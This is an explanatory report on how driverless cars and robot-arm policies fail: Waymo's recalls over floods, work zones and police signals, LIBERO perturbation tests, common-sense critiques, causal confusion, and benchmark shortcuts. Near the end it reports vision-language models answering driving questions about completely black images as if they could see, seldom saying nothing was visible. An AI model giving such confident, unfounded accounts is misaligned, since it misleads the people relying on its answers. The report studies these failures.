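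The software had evidently detected the water and registered that it might be impassable, so the failure came between that assessment and braking. The software may have underestimated the depth, which is hard to judge from the surface. It may have given too much weight to the danger of the car being hit from behind if it stopped in a fast lane. Or its rules may have required only slower driving when water might be impassable. The filing describes the defect as slowing without stopping "on higher speed roadways", which hints at the second explanation but is consistent with all three.

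People also drive into floods, usually because they think they will get through. The San Antonio car's behavior is odd because it responded to the warning by slowing down, which is sensible on a wet road but no help in water deep enough to carry a car away.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May. Its repair, which it called interim, used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high, but did not change how the cars handled water. Waymo said it was working on "additional software safeguards" (TTNews, 2026), and NHTSA (2026) listed the final remedy as under development. Later in May, Waymo also paused its service in Atlanta and San Antonio because of flooded roads (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo suspends freeway driving amid safety concerns*).

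### Freeway work zones, spring 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a freeway construction zone, and on April 19 five more did the same. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes these zones as "pre-planned", so information about the closures existed before the cars arrived. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to identify closures.

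On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking off a closed lane and into lanes where crews were working. A passenger, Elliot Slade, posted a frightened account of a ride that week, saying that the car "blasted through cones", swerved around trucks at highway speed and sped away from the police (SFist, 2026). The filing is less dramatic, but it confirms that cars may "drive at speed" in such work zones.

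Waymo said the May entries happened because the software had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" had not recognized the construction zone. In the first case, the car recognized the zone but misjudged which danger was worse. The second is a perception problem, in which the car detected cones without recognizing that together they closed a lane. Waymo didn't say how many of the seven cars made each error, or what the other hazards were.

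Waymo stopped freeway rides again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them higher priority as hazards and slows the car when it may already be inside one. Waymo also improved its advance information on planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. Every driverless car had the update by June 29. Public freeway rides resumed on July 29, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

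### The November ban and two more recalls

Incidents in closed freeway lanes continued after the June update. According to Rivers, Waymo's next recall documents list eight between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that in one case that month, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

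A day after the US 101 incident, another Waymo car came upon a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, highway patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them, for example to give workers time to clear the road ahead. The Waymo car tried to overtake the patrol cars and went briefly onto the shoulder before officers blocked its way.

Neither Waymo nor the state has published what the software registered on I-280. If it treated the patrol cars as ordinary slow vehicles, it would naturally have passed them. Human drivers hold back because they realize the police are driving slowly on purpose, even if they have never seen a traffic break and can't see the reason for it. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but the filing mentions this only for cars that detect they may be in a construction zone.

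California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit on November 11 to bar its driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo described these incidents more mildly as "recent freeway construction zone encounters" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The company then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Before the driverless cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that they can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. It can continue testing there with a trained specialist in the car.

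On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The recall for closed freeway lanes had no final remedy when Rivers described it on November 30. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways until there is one.

The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. Together, the two accounts suggest that the car stopped when signaled and moved again once it could no longer see the officer, although the order to stop still applied. That would resemble the Cruise crash, in which the software planned its next movement after losing track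 of the pedestrian, who was still under the car. Waymo finished updating the software for this fault on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

### Other operators

Waymo's competitors have had comparable failures. In May 2025, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled the software in 270 vehicles after one wrongly predicted another car's path and collided with it in Las Vegas. That August, a taxi from Apollo Go, Baidu's driverless service, fell into a construction pit in Chongqing while carrying a passenger, who was unhurt. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's driver-assistance software had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes. Tesla's failures are harder to compare because a human driver is supposed to supervise the car and can correct many errors before they become incidents.

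These examples show that more than one company's software makes wrong predictions and misses road closures. They can't be used to rank the companies, because the companies drive different distances on different roads and face disclosure rules that vary by country and by whether a person is behind the wheel.

### Which repairs held

Closed freeway lanes are the clearest case of a failure that recurred after a fix. Waymo's filing for the June recall lists 13 entries into closed lanes in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and the later documents list 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. These counts are a weak measure of the June update's effect, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period and had a larger fleet in the autumn. They also leave out the closures that the cars handled correctly. The failure rate may have fallen considerably. Even so, after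 engineers had studied the 13 entries and rewritten the software for this situation, the cars could not reliably keep out of closed lanes.

The school bus record is more ambiguous, because a repair can remove one cause of a failure and leave others. All 12 citations that Waymo attributes to the August 2025 release date from before the update was complete, so the update may well have removed that fault. Cars still went on passing buses, in one case after a remote worker's mistake. NHTSA may find that the later incidents had several unrelated causes, or that the original fault survived in some form. Waymo's report of no citations since March is encouraging, but the count is the company's own and covers the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A citation also requires somebody to notice and report the violation.

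Waymo has responded to floods, and now to dangers on freeways, by keeping its cars away from them. This protects passengers and road workers immediately, but a long period without another flooded car would reveal little about the software, because it would have had few chances to fail. The restrictions also depend on people knowing about the danger in advance, from a weather forecast or a schedule of roadworks, so they would not prevent a car from meeting a sudden flood from a burst water main. The update for power cuts has a similar weakness, and only another large power cut will test it properly. The hand-signal update is too recent to judge.

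The biggest gap in the public record is the kind of evidence investigators had in Tempe, where they could list each label and predicted path in the last six seconds. None of Waymo's three filings on buses, floods and work zones includes such a log or mentions the vision-language model in Waymo's driving software. Outsiders can't tell whether that model was running in San Antonio, whether it produced a warning about the water, or whether another part of the system overrode one. Each possibility would point to a different weakness. The NTSB may recover some of this detail for the school buses. When it opened its Austin investigation in early 2026, it expected to publish a full report within one to two years.

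## Robot arms that repeat a learned movement when the task has changed

Robot arms are easier to study than robotaxis. Outsiders can rarely see why a robotaxi made a mistake, and nobody can repeat a real event such as a flood to find out. With a robot arm, researchers can run the same scene in a simulator thousands of times and change one thing at a time, which they call a perturbation test. If moving a bottle makes the arm miss it but repainting the table makes no difference, the policy evidently depends on the bottle's position and not on the table's color. In 2025 and 2026, several groups ran such tests on vision-language-action models (VLAs), most of which scored above 90% on the field's most widely used benchmark. Some changes cut the success rate to nearly zero. In other tests, the arm kept doing the old task after the researchers changed it.

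### Test tasks that nearly repeat the training tasks

The benchmark is LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks from 2023. Researchers mostly use 40 of them, in four suites of ten:

- In the Object suite, the arm puts a named grocery item, such as salad dressing, into a basket. Each target has its own set of other groceries around it.
- In the Spatial suite, the arm always moves a black bowl onto a plate, but the bowl starts in a different place in each task.
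- In the Goal suite, all ten tasks start from the same scene. Only the instruction reveals whether the bowl should go on the stove or on the plate.
- Tasks in the Long suite mostly have two steps, such as turning on the stove and putting a moka pot on it.

Developers train a model on demonstrations of these tasks and test it on the same tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the instruction, objects, background and criterion for success are identical in training and testing. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds that even the instructions match character for character. A policy could therefore score highly either by looking for the bottle or by going to where it has always been.

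LIBERO also requires little of the general knowledge that models learn from the web. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, built a policy with only 49 million weights and no vision-language model. It scored 97.0%, while OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used VLA with 7 billion weights, scores 97.1%.

### The missing bottle

Zhou and colleagues modified LIBERO to look for weaknesses that the high scores didn't show. In one Object task, the arm is told to pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket. When they removed the dressing, the arm still reached for the spot where it usually stood and closed the gripper on air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm grasped the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", the arm picked up the dressing in almost exactly the usual way.

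The paper gives no counts for these demonstrations, but it does report success rates for tests in which the team moved objects. The rates for OpenVLA (an earlier version of OpenVLA-OFT) and Physical Intelligence's π0 fell to zero once the team moved objects more than 0.2 "units", a length the paper doesn't define. The newer π0.5 sometimes succeeded at distances up to about 0.4 units. When the team moved objects in the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of trials and the other two models in none.

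An arm can fail a trial by going to the object's old position or by fumbling. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, distinguished these failures by recording where the gripper first closed. They tested six VLAs on five Object tasks, using LIBERO-PRO scenes in which the requested object had swapped places with another. Five of the models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old place, on the wrong object. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. This is strong evidence of repetition, because an arm that merely saw poorly would miss in various directions.

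Zhou and colleagues also tried combining tasks. Their model could put the bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but it consistently failed when one instruction asked for both.

### Cameras, starting poses and delays

Other tests leave the task alone and change the conditions. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, made seven kinds of change and tested ten models. Three of them had these success rates, in percent:

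| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera position | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Background textures | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Layout of objects | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 |

Fei and colleagues summarize the worst results as a fall from 95% to below 30% under "modest" changes. Some of the changes were larger than that suggests, since the camera could end up twice as far away or well around to the side of the scene. The layout results combine two kinds of change, adding extra objects to the table and moving the target. Several models, including π0, performed well with the extra objects but much worse when the target had moved.

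OpenVLA-OFT uses a second camera on the robot's wrist, and a version without it succeeded only 16.8% of the time when the main camera was moved. Further training on more than 20,000 varied simulated runs raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the final benchmark from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose. The new training data varied the camera but not the starting pose, so the model improved most on a kind of change it had been trained on.

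A larger test, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed in November 2026. It ran seven models through 93,800 trials with 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. The disturbances affected the camera images, the instruction, the arm's readings of its own position, the commands sent to its motors, or the scene. The models succeeded in 79 to 97% of trials without disturbances and in 40 to 63% with them. Covering part of the camera image did the most damage, cutting the models' success rate to about a third of normal on average, and delayed commands harmed all seven models.

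The models differed greatly on other disturbances. Motion blur left UniVLA with 2% of its normal success, while TBD-VLA kept about 68% even at the strongest setting. AVA-VLA and CogACT scored 95% and 94% in normal conditions but averaged 50% and 58% with disturbances. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction cut the success of OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA to almost zero, though the other five models kept at least 60% of their normal success. That result is odd for OpenVLA-OFT, which had coped fairly well in LIBERO-Plus with reworded instructions, some of which contained irrelevant remarks. The format of the added clause may have mattered more than its content.

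In LIBERO-MOR, barely visible image noise cut π0.5's success rate from 97% to 74%, and most other disturbances lowered it about as much even at their mildest. Yet the rate rose from 75.5% with one unrelated object on the table to 93% with five, even though more clutter should make the task harder. How the team ran the disturbed trials may account for part of the loss, but the paper doesn't explain the pattern. Comparisons between the mild and strong versions of a disturbance are probably more reliable than the overall fall in success.

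### Why a model may ignore its instructions

The gibberish result seems the strangest of these failures, but it has a simple explanation in the training data. Suppose the data contain only two scenes. In one, soup stands on the left and the instruction is always "pick up the soup". In the other, among different groceries, salad dressing stands on the right and the instruction is always "pick up the dressing". At least three policies can reproduce the demonstrations:

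- a scene policy, which goes left or right depending on which groceries it sees;
- a word policy, which goes left for "soup" and right for "dressing";
- a search policy, which finds the named item in the image and reaches for it.

All three policies can reach the same average loss, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy gives the demonstrated movement. As with the traffic light and the brake lights, training therefore does not favor any of them. But only the search policy will reach the dressing if someone moves it to the left, and the scene policy will make the same movement even if the instruction is replaced with gibberish.

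Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, give the general form of the argument. Let $v$ be the scene, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. $H(x \mid y)$, the conditional entropy, measures how uncertain $x$ remains for someone who knows $y$, and it is zero when $y$ settles $x$ completely. The lowest possible average loss is $H(a \mid v)$ for a policy that uses only the scene and $H(a \mid v, \ell)$ for one that also uses the instruction. The difference between them is

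$$H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \;=\; H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v, a) \;\le\; H(\ell \mid v).$$

Both sides of the equality measure the information that the instruction and the action share once the scene is known. If every scene comes with only one instruction, $H(\ell \mid v) = 0$, so the difference is zero and a policy that never uses the instruction can reach the same loss as one that does. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) extends this to data in which the scene almost determines the instruction. It proves that if $H(\ell \mid v)$ is at most a small number $\epsilon$, ignoring the instruction raises the best possible loss by at most $\epsilon$. It adds that the policy without language is simpler, which may make it easier to learn.

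In the Goal suite, by contrast, ten tasks share one scene. If the tasks are equally common and need different movements, a policy that uses only the scene can do no better than give each movement a probability of 0.1, for a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. A policy that also uses the instruction can get its loss close to zero, so training then strongly favors using it.

In the Long suite, eight of the ten tasks each have their own scene. The other two share a living room, where the arm must put either the soup and tomato sauce or the cream cheese and butter into the basket. The penalty for ignoring the instruction is $0.2 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.14$.

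### Checking the suites one by one

The derivation also predicts how often a policy without instructions can succeed. The limit should be close to 100% on Object and Spatial and about 10% on Goal. On Long it should be about 90%, because the policy has to guess between the two living-room tasks. Lian and colleagues trained one model without instructions and another with them. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, instead took models that had trained with instructions and left the instruction blank during the test. The success rates, in percent, were:

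| Suite | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions | OpenVLA-OFT, blank instruction | π0.5, blank instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 99.6 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 31.6 |
| Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 | 58.0 | 55.0 |
| Long | 86.0 | 92.0 | not reported | 56.6 |
| Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 | 12.0 | 5.8 |

The model trained without instructions comes close to the predicted limits, especially on Goal. This shows only that the scene is enough to do most of the tasks, not that a model given instructions will ignore them. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success on Object barely drops while π0.5's falls by about two-thirds, and Grant and colleagues found that a smaller model, SmolVLA, failed all 500 trials. When relying on the scene or the instruction gives the same training loss, other factors, such as a model's architecture or what it learned earlier, determine which one it uses.

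A model may fail when given a blank instruction simply because it has never received one, so a more informative test is to keep the scene and ask for something else in it. *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026) reports that in such a test on the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT never lifted the newly requested object and lifted the original one in 94% of trials. Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do each task, and it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

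Li and colleagues show that VLAs make more use of language than Fei and colleagues had concluded from their blank-instruction test. They gave models the instruction for another task in the same suite and measured how far the success rate fell. On the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to zero. The older OpenVLA depended on the instruction in every suite, but it was rather sensitive to the exact wording. When the team reworded the instructions in the Spatial suite, its success rate dropped from 85.6% to 47.6%. Further training on reworded instructions removed the loss, while the same amount of training on the original wording did not.

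A model can also use the instruction without looking for the object it names. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a different object in a familiar scene, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and a third model moved the arm to where the scene's usual target had stood, as the scene policy in the example would. π0 and its variant π0-FAST, and π0.5 in most trials, moved it to where the requested object had stood in that object's own training scene, as the word policy would.

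### How well "memorization" fits

Zhou and colleagues attribute the high LIBERO scores to "rote memorization" of movements and layouts, but the models don't simply play back recorded movements. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the camera images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero, so the models were using the images. Moving the camera or blurring its images also caused large losses, which wouldn't happen if the arm were only replaying a recording. These losses show that the models depend on images that look like the ones in training, which is a different weakness from repeating a fixed movement.

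The starting-pose results fit both explanations. A LIBERO command specifies how far the hand should move from its current position, so a played-back movement that begins in the wrong place also ends there by the same error. A policy that relies on its cameras could fail too, because its training rarely included images of the arm in that position.

The evidence that the arm repeats learned movements comes from the tests that changed the task itself, where the bottle was missing, objects were swapped or a familiar scene came with a new request. Even in these tests, the arm seems to repeat a destination more than an exact movement. The scene or the instruction determines which familiar place the arm reaches for, and the cameras help guide the hand there.

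In π0.5, a learned destination competes with information about where the object is. Zhang and colleagues measured the network's attention, the weights that determine how much one part of its input influences the processing of another. After they moved a wine bottle, attention from the bottle's name to its new position rose from 0 to 30%, but the arm still mostly went to moved objects' old positions. The researchers then blocked two routes by which the instruction affects the movement.

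The instruction reaches the part of the network that produces actions by two routes. One goes through the image, where the network can match the object's name with what the camera shows, and the other is direct. By a stricter count than before, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, because both routes sent the arm to the same place.

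The team then strengthened the effect of the first route and subtracted the effect of the second, without retraining the model. On moved objects in the Object suite, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. So π0.5 had information about the object's new position and partly used it, but the link between the name and the old position usually had a stronger effect. The same cuts did not help π0, which suggests that it had no such usable information.

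### Real robot arms

Grant and colleagues made a physical robot arm do a different task from the one requested by altering its network's internal activity. They trained the network, π0.5, on seven tabletop tasks, such as stacking blocks and putting a plush toy in a bowl, and it succeeded in 76% of trials. They then recorded its activity during one task and copied it over the activity during another. The arm did the recorded task instead of the requested one in all 26 trials when they copied in one direction between the two tasks and in 18 of 26 when they copied in the other, but it never did so without this interference.

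Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording. When they substituted the recorded activity, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed on empty air or the wrong block. They think this mechanism explains the failures in simulation, where they found the same effect in several models. But they replaced the activity in late layers of the network, just before it produces a movement. By then, the recorded activity probably already specified where to go, so even a policy that had located the object correctly might have gone to the old position.

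Without the recorded activity, the real arm followed the object to its new position, unlike most of the simulated arms. This counts against the idea that VLAs can only return to memorized places. The reason for the difference may be that real demonstrations vary more, since people rarely put a toy back in exactly the same spot, but the experiment didn't test this. It also covered only one model and one pair of tasks.

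Other evidence from real robots is mixed. Chen, Yang and colleagues show a real two-armed robot adjusting to a displaced object, but they offer this as qualitative evidence. Physical Intelligence's newer π0.7 did part of the air-fryer task without any demonstrations of it, which a policy limited to repeating whole learned tasks could not do. But models also ignore instructions outside simulation. Grant and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Huang and others that found similar results on physical robots. Lian and colleagues trained a model on two large collections of real-robot recordings and found that removing the instructions raised its training loss only from 0.08 to 0.13. In those recordings too, much of what the robot was supposed to do could usually be inferred from the scene.

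## The view that these machines lack understanding

A person who can't find the salad dressing looks around the table, because they know what they want and that bottles can be moved. Most of the simulated arms in LIBERO-PRO went to the old spot instead. Several well-known critics of AI would say that the machine has learned which movements go with which images but doesn't know what the images show. They have made this argument mostly about cars.

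### Snowmen, pigeons and parades

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, observes in The Next Web's *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (2021) that people drive over a paper bag in the road but go around broken glass. They stop for a dog but keep driving toward pigeons because they expect the birds to fly off. They might drive through a heap of snow but steer around a snowman. Since a snowman can't walk, drivers don't need to wait for one to cross the road.

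Mitchell calls this knowledge common sense. Much of it is what psychologists call core knowledge, which people are born with or learn as infants. For example, they know that a hidden object still exists and that other people have intentions. Programmers have tried for decades to write common sense down, but people aren't aware of having most of it. Mitchell doubts that more training data or more rules will supply it. She thinks a machine would need the right innate knowledge and would have to learn actively in the world, as a child does.

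The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives more weight to rare events in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*. In this 2023 essay, he quotes a 2016 interview in which he said that people who see something unfamiliar can work out what it might be and "how it might have gotten there". How an object got there is often a clue to what will happen next. A sofa in the fast lane probably fell off a truck, so there may be cushions farther on and somebody on the shoulder about to run back for them. Marcus's own example is a parade. A driver who has hardly ever seen one still decides to stop and wait, but a car's software may fail to recognize a mass of people because it learned to detect them one at a time.

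By 2023 Marcus acknowledged that rain and snow caused driverless cars fewer problems than in 2016. But a driverless car had just got stuck in concrete, and he concluded that "there's always something new," however much data the cars are trained on.

### Perception under uncertainty

In *Rethinking the maturity of artificial intelligence in safety-critical settings*, Missy Cummings, an engineer who later advised NHTSA, traces the weakness to perception. She uses a distinction from cognitive science between bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from sensory input, and top-down reasoning, which fills the gaps with expectations. When snow covers part of a lane marking, a driver sees the visible pieces and infers the rest. In her account, machine learning does only bottom-up reasoning. This makes it brittle, so a small change in conditions can make it fail.

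Cummings ranks driving tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Staying between clear lane lines is a skill, and machines do it well. Stopping at a stop sign requires picking the right rule. Recognizing a stop sign half hidden by leaves requires knowledge, and sorting out several contradictory signs requires expertise. When a car fails at one of the harder tasks, engineers usually collect more examples of that case, which she calls "finger-in-the-dyke engineering".

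In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, written for IEEE Spectrum after her time at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Missy Cummings argues that estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgment. In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi started a left turn across traffic and then braked in the middle of the intersection. Its software had predicted that an oncoming car would turn, although that car was going too fast to do so. The oncoming car went straight and hit the robotaxi.

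Some of her cases fit the theory less well. In March 2023 another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated where the rear of the bus would be from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected correct lidar readings. The software did use a top-down expectation, but it was wrong for this bus. She also describes a driverless shuttle that stayed still while a truck slowly backed toward it. The truck driver expected the shuttle to give way, but it could not reverse, so a better grasp of the driver's intentions would have helped only a little.

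### The argument in steps

Mitchell, Marcus and Cummings differ in emphasis, but their reasoning can be put as one argument:

1. Roads and homes keep producing situations unlike any in the training data.
2. To act suitably in such a situation, a driver or robot has to use general knowledge about what things are, what causes them and what people are trying to do.
3. Current machines learn statistical links between inputs and actions, and this does not give them that knowledge.
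4. So they will keep failing in new situations, and adding more examples of old ones will not stop it.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is too strong, because a car can sometimes get by without knowing what is going on, for example by stopping for any large object it fails to identify. But stopping is sometimes wrong, as it was for Waymo's cars at San Francisco's dark traffic lights, and a car that stops for everything gets hit from behind. Mitchell expected the lack of common sense to be the main obstacle to the wide use of driverless cars. Waymo now runs thousands of them, so either ordinary driving needs less common sense than she thought or the cars have acquired more of it.

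Most of the experimental work bears on the third premise. It asks which cues a trained policy actually uses.

### Causal confusion

A policy can go wrong by mistaking an effect of an action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), the classic account, describes a hypothetical case in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both networks match the recordings well, but the first drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

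Suppose, for example, that a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes for 50 of them in a row because of a pedestrian. The light is on in a frame if the driver was braking in the frame before. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on will be wrong in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, and right in the other 998, for a score of 99.8%. But when the policy drives by itself, the light is off at the start, so the policy doesn't brake, the light never comes on, and the car hits any pedestrian in its path.

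The mathematics of causation has a notation for the mistake. $P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$ is how often the driver brakes in frames where the light happens to be on. $P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$ is how often the driver would brake if somebody reached in and switched the light on. In the example,

$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) = \tfrac{49}{50} = 0.98, \qquad P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = P(\text{brake}) = 0.05.$$

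Imitation learning estimates the first quantity, but a policy that chooses its own actions needs the second, because its actions affect its next observations.

The dashboard example is only an illustration. De Haan and colleagues trained policies on two simple control tasks and three Atari games, with and without the demonstrator's previous action in the input. In the games, that action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it or never caught up. In Pong, the policy given the number predicted the demonstrator's moves better on held-out recordings but played worse.

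They found the same pattern in another group's results from a realistic driving game. A network that also received the car's recent path predicted the human driver better than one that didn't. But when it drove, it averaged 6.5 collisions and 2.9 interventions, compared with 3.4 and 1.3 for the other network, though the collision counts varied widely. The recent path contains useful information, but it also shows what the driver was just doing, which is usually what the driver does next.

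Their remedy was to train one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then test it with different subsets to find which worked. After a few dozen trials on the two control tasks, the method had identified the true causes. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number. The method worked only if the inputs had first been separated into distinct factors, which is much harder for a street than for Pong. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) narrowed the problem to copying the previous action and reduced this copying using recordings alone.

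The main reply came from Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), several of them at the self-driving company Aurora, in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. They blame limited data or an inadequate network for the problem, which they call covariate shift (another name for distribution shift), and deny that it is about causes at all. They argue that the pedestrian is visible in the recording, so nothing the policy needs is hidden from it, and that training does favor a policy that watches for pedestrians, even if only because of two frames in a thousand. With unlimited recordings that cover every situation, and a network able to represent what the driver does, they say plain imitation would find the right policy.

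Spencer and colleagues also describe when the problem can be fixed. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance of a mistake at each step and $T$ the number of steps. If mistakes compound, as when a car drifts toward the curb, the expected total can grow as fast as $T^2\epsilon$. If the policy can recover, the total stays near $T\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, that is up to 10 mistakes compared with 0.1. Spencer and colleagues prove that a simulator and the existing recordings are enough to keep the total near $T\epsilon$, provided the human demonstrators sometimes visited every situation the policy will get into. If they didn't, a human has to be available to tell the policy what to do.

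This seems a good answer to the claim that imitation must confuse causes with effects. It is a weaker answer to Marcus, because the proof assumes that the recordings cover everything, and his objection is that they never will.

Later work suggests that better training reduces the problem. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to noise in the human drivers' paths and trains the planner partly on what its own perception detects. The planner beat the earlier methods in the comparison, but it completed only about 49% of the routes in Bench2Drive, a demanding simulated test.

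### Driving with blank cameras

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who has often written with Marcus, warns against assuming that a program that passes a test is as intelligent as a person who passes it.

Many researchers compared their planners on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. They scored a planner by how closely its path for the next three seconds matched the human driver's, and by how often that path hit something. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, built a small network called Ego-MLP that had no cameras. It received only the car's speed, acceleration and heading angle, plus a command such as "turn left". They compared it with two leading planners, UniAD and VAD:

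| Planner | What it receives | Average distance from human path | Paths that hit something | Paths that cross the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Cameras | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Cameras | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD | Blank images and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
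| Ego-MLP | Own motion | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |

On the two usual measures, the network without cameras did as well as the best planners. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, it detected no objects, yet its paths were on average only about 9 cm farther from the human driver's. When they left the images alone and halved the speed they gave it, the error rose to more than 3 meters.

Li and colleagues mostly blame the data and the scoring. In 73.9% of nuScenes the car is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. On a measure they added, shown in the last column of the table, Ego-MLP does clearly worse than UniAD. They also found that teaching their own planner to detect the road layout made it collide less in turns but more on straight roads. So cameras help when the car has to respond to what is around it, but using them well rarely improves the test score.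 The speed experiment still counts against VAD, which had learned to depend on its own motion, though training on mostly straight driving did little to teach it anything else.

Researchers have since built harder tests. NAVSIM leaves out the easiest scenes and simulates whether the planned path would be safe. A network given only the car's own motion scores 66.4 out of 100 there, compared with 93.7 for DrivoR, a strong planner with cameras. But a planner can score well on NAVSIM without seeing the current scene. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored information from earlier drives past the same place. DrivoR still scored 91.1, even though the stored information could show that there was a crosswalk ahead but not whether anyone was on it.

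Löwens and colleagues explain that NAVSIM plans cover only four seconds and begin with the car already moving as the human drove it. If the human had started braking for a red light, the car's initial motion revealed this, and the planner's memory of a crosswalk made it sensible to keep braking. The planner also drove cautiously where traffic was usually heavy.

The trick worked much less well on Bench2Drive, where each drive starts from a standstill, lasts far longer and includes traffic that the car has to react to. The planner completed 9.5% of routes with memories and 30.5% with cameras. This supports the reply that the shortcut comes from the test. A high NAVSIM score is no evidence that DrivoR takes traffic into account, but the NAVSIM result doesn't show that it ignores traffic when it has cameras. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that planners rely on the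 car's own motion partly because the usual network design mixes it with the scene, and that they rely on it much less when the two are processed separately.

### Plausible answers about black images

Vision-language models seemed to offer a way around these problems because they have general knowledge from the web and can give reasons for their decisions. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models base those reasons on the images. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 question-answer pairs about driving scenes, on topics such as which way a car is moving or what the driver should do next. They asked 12 models the questions using clear images, images degraded in 15 ways, and completely black images.

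Many models answered about as well when the images were completely black. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, kept about 95% of its score on open questions about prediction and planning. On multiple-choice questions about how objects were moving, it got 59.0% right with clear images and 59.5% with black ones, where guessing would give about 33%. People with clear images got 93.3%. The models' answers seldom mentioned that nothing was visible unless the question brought it up.

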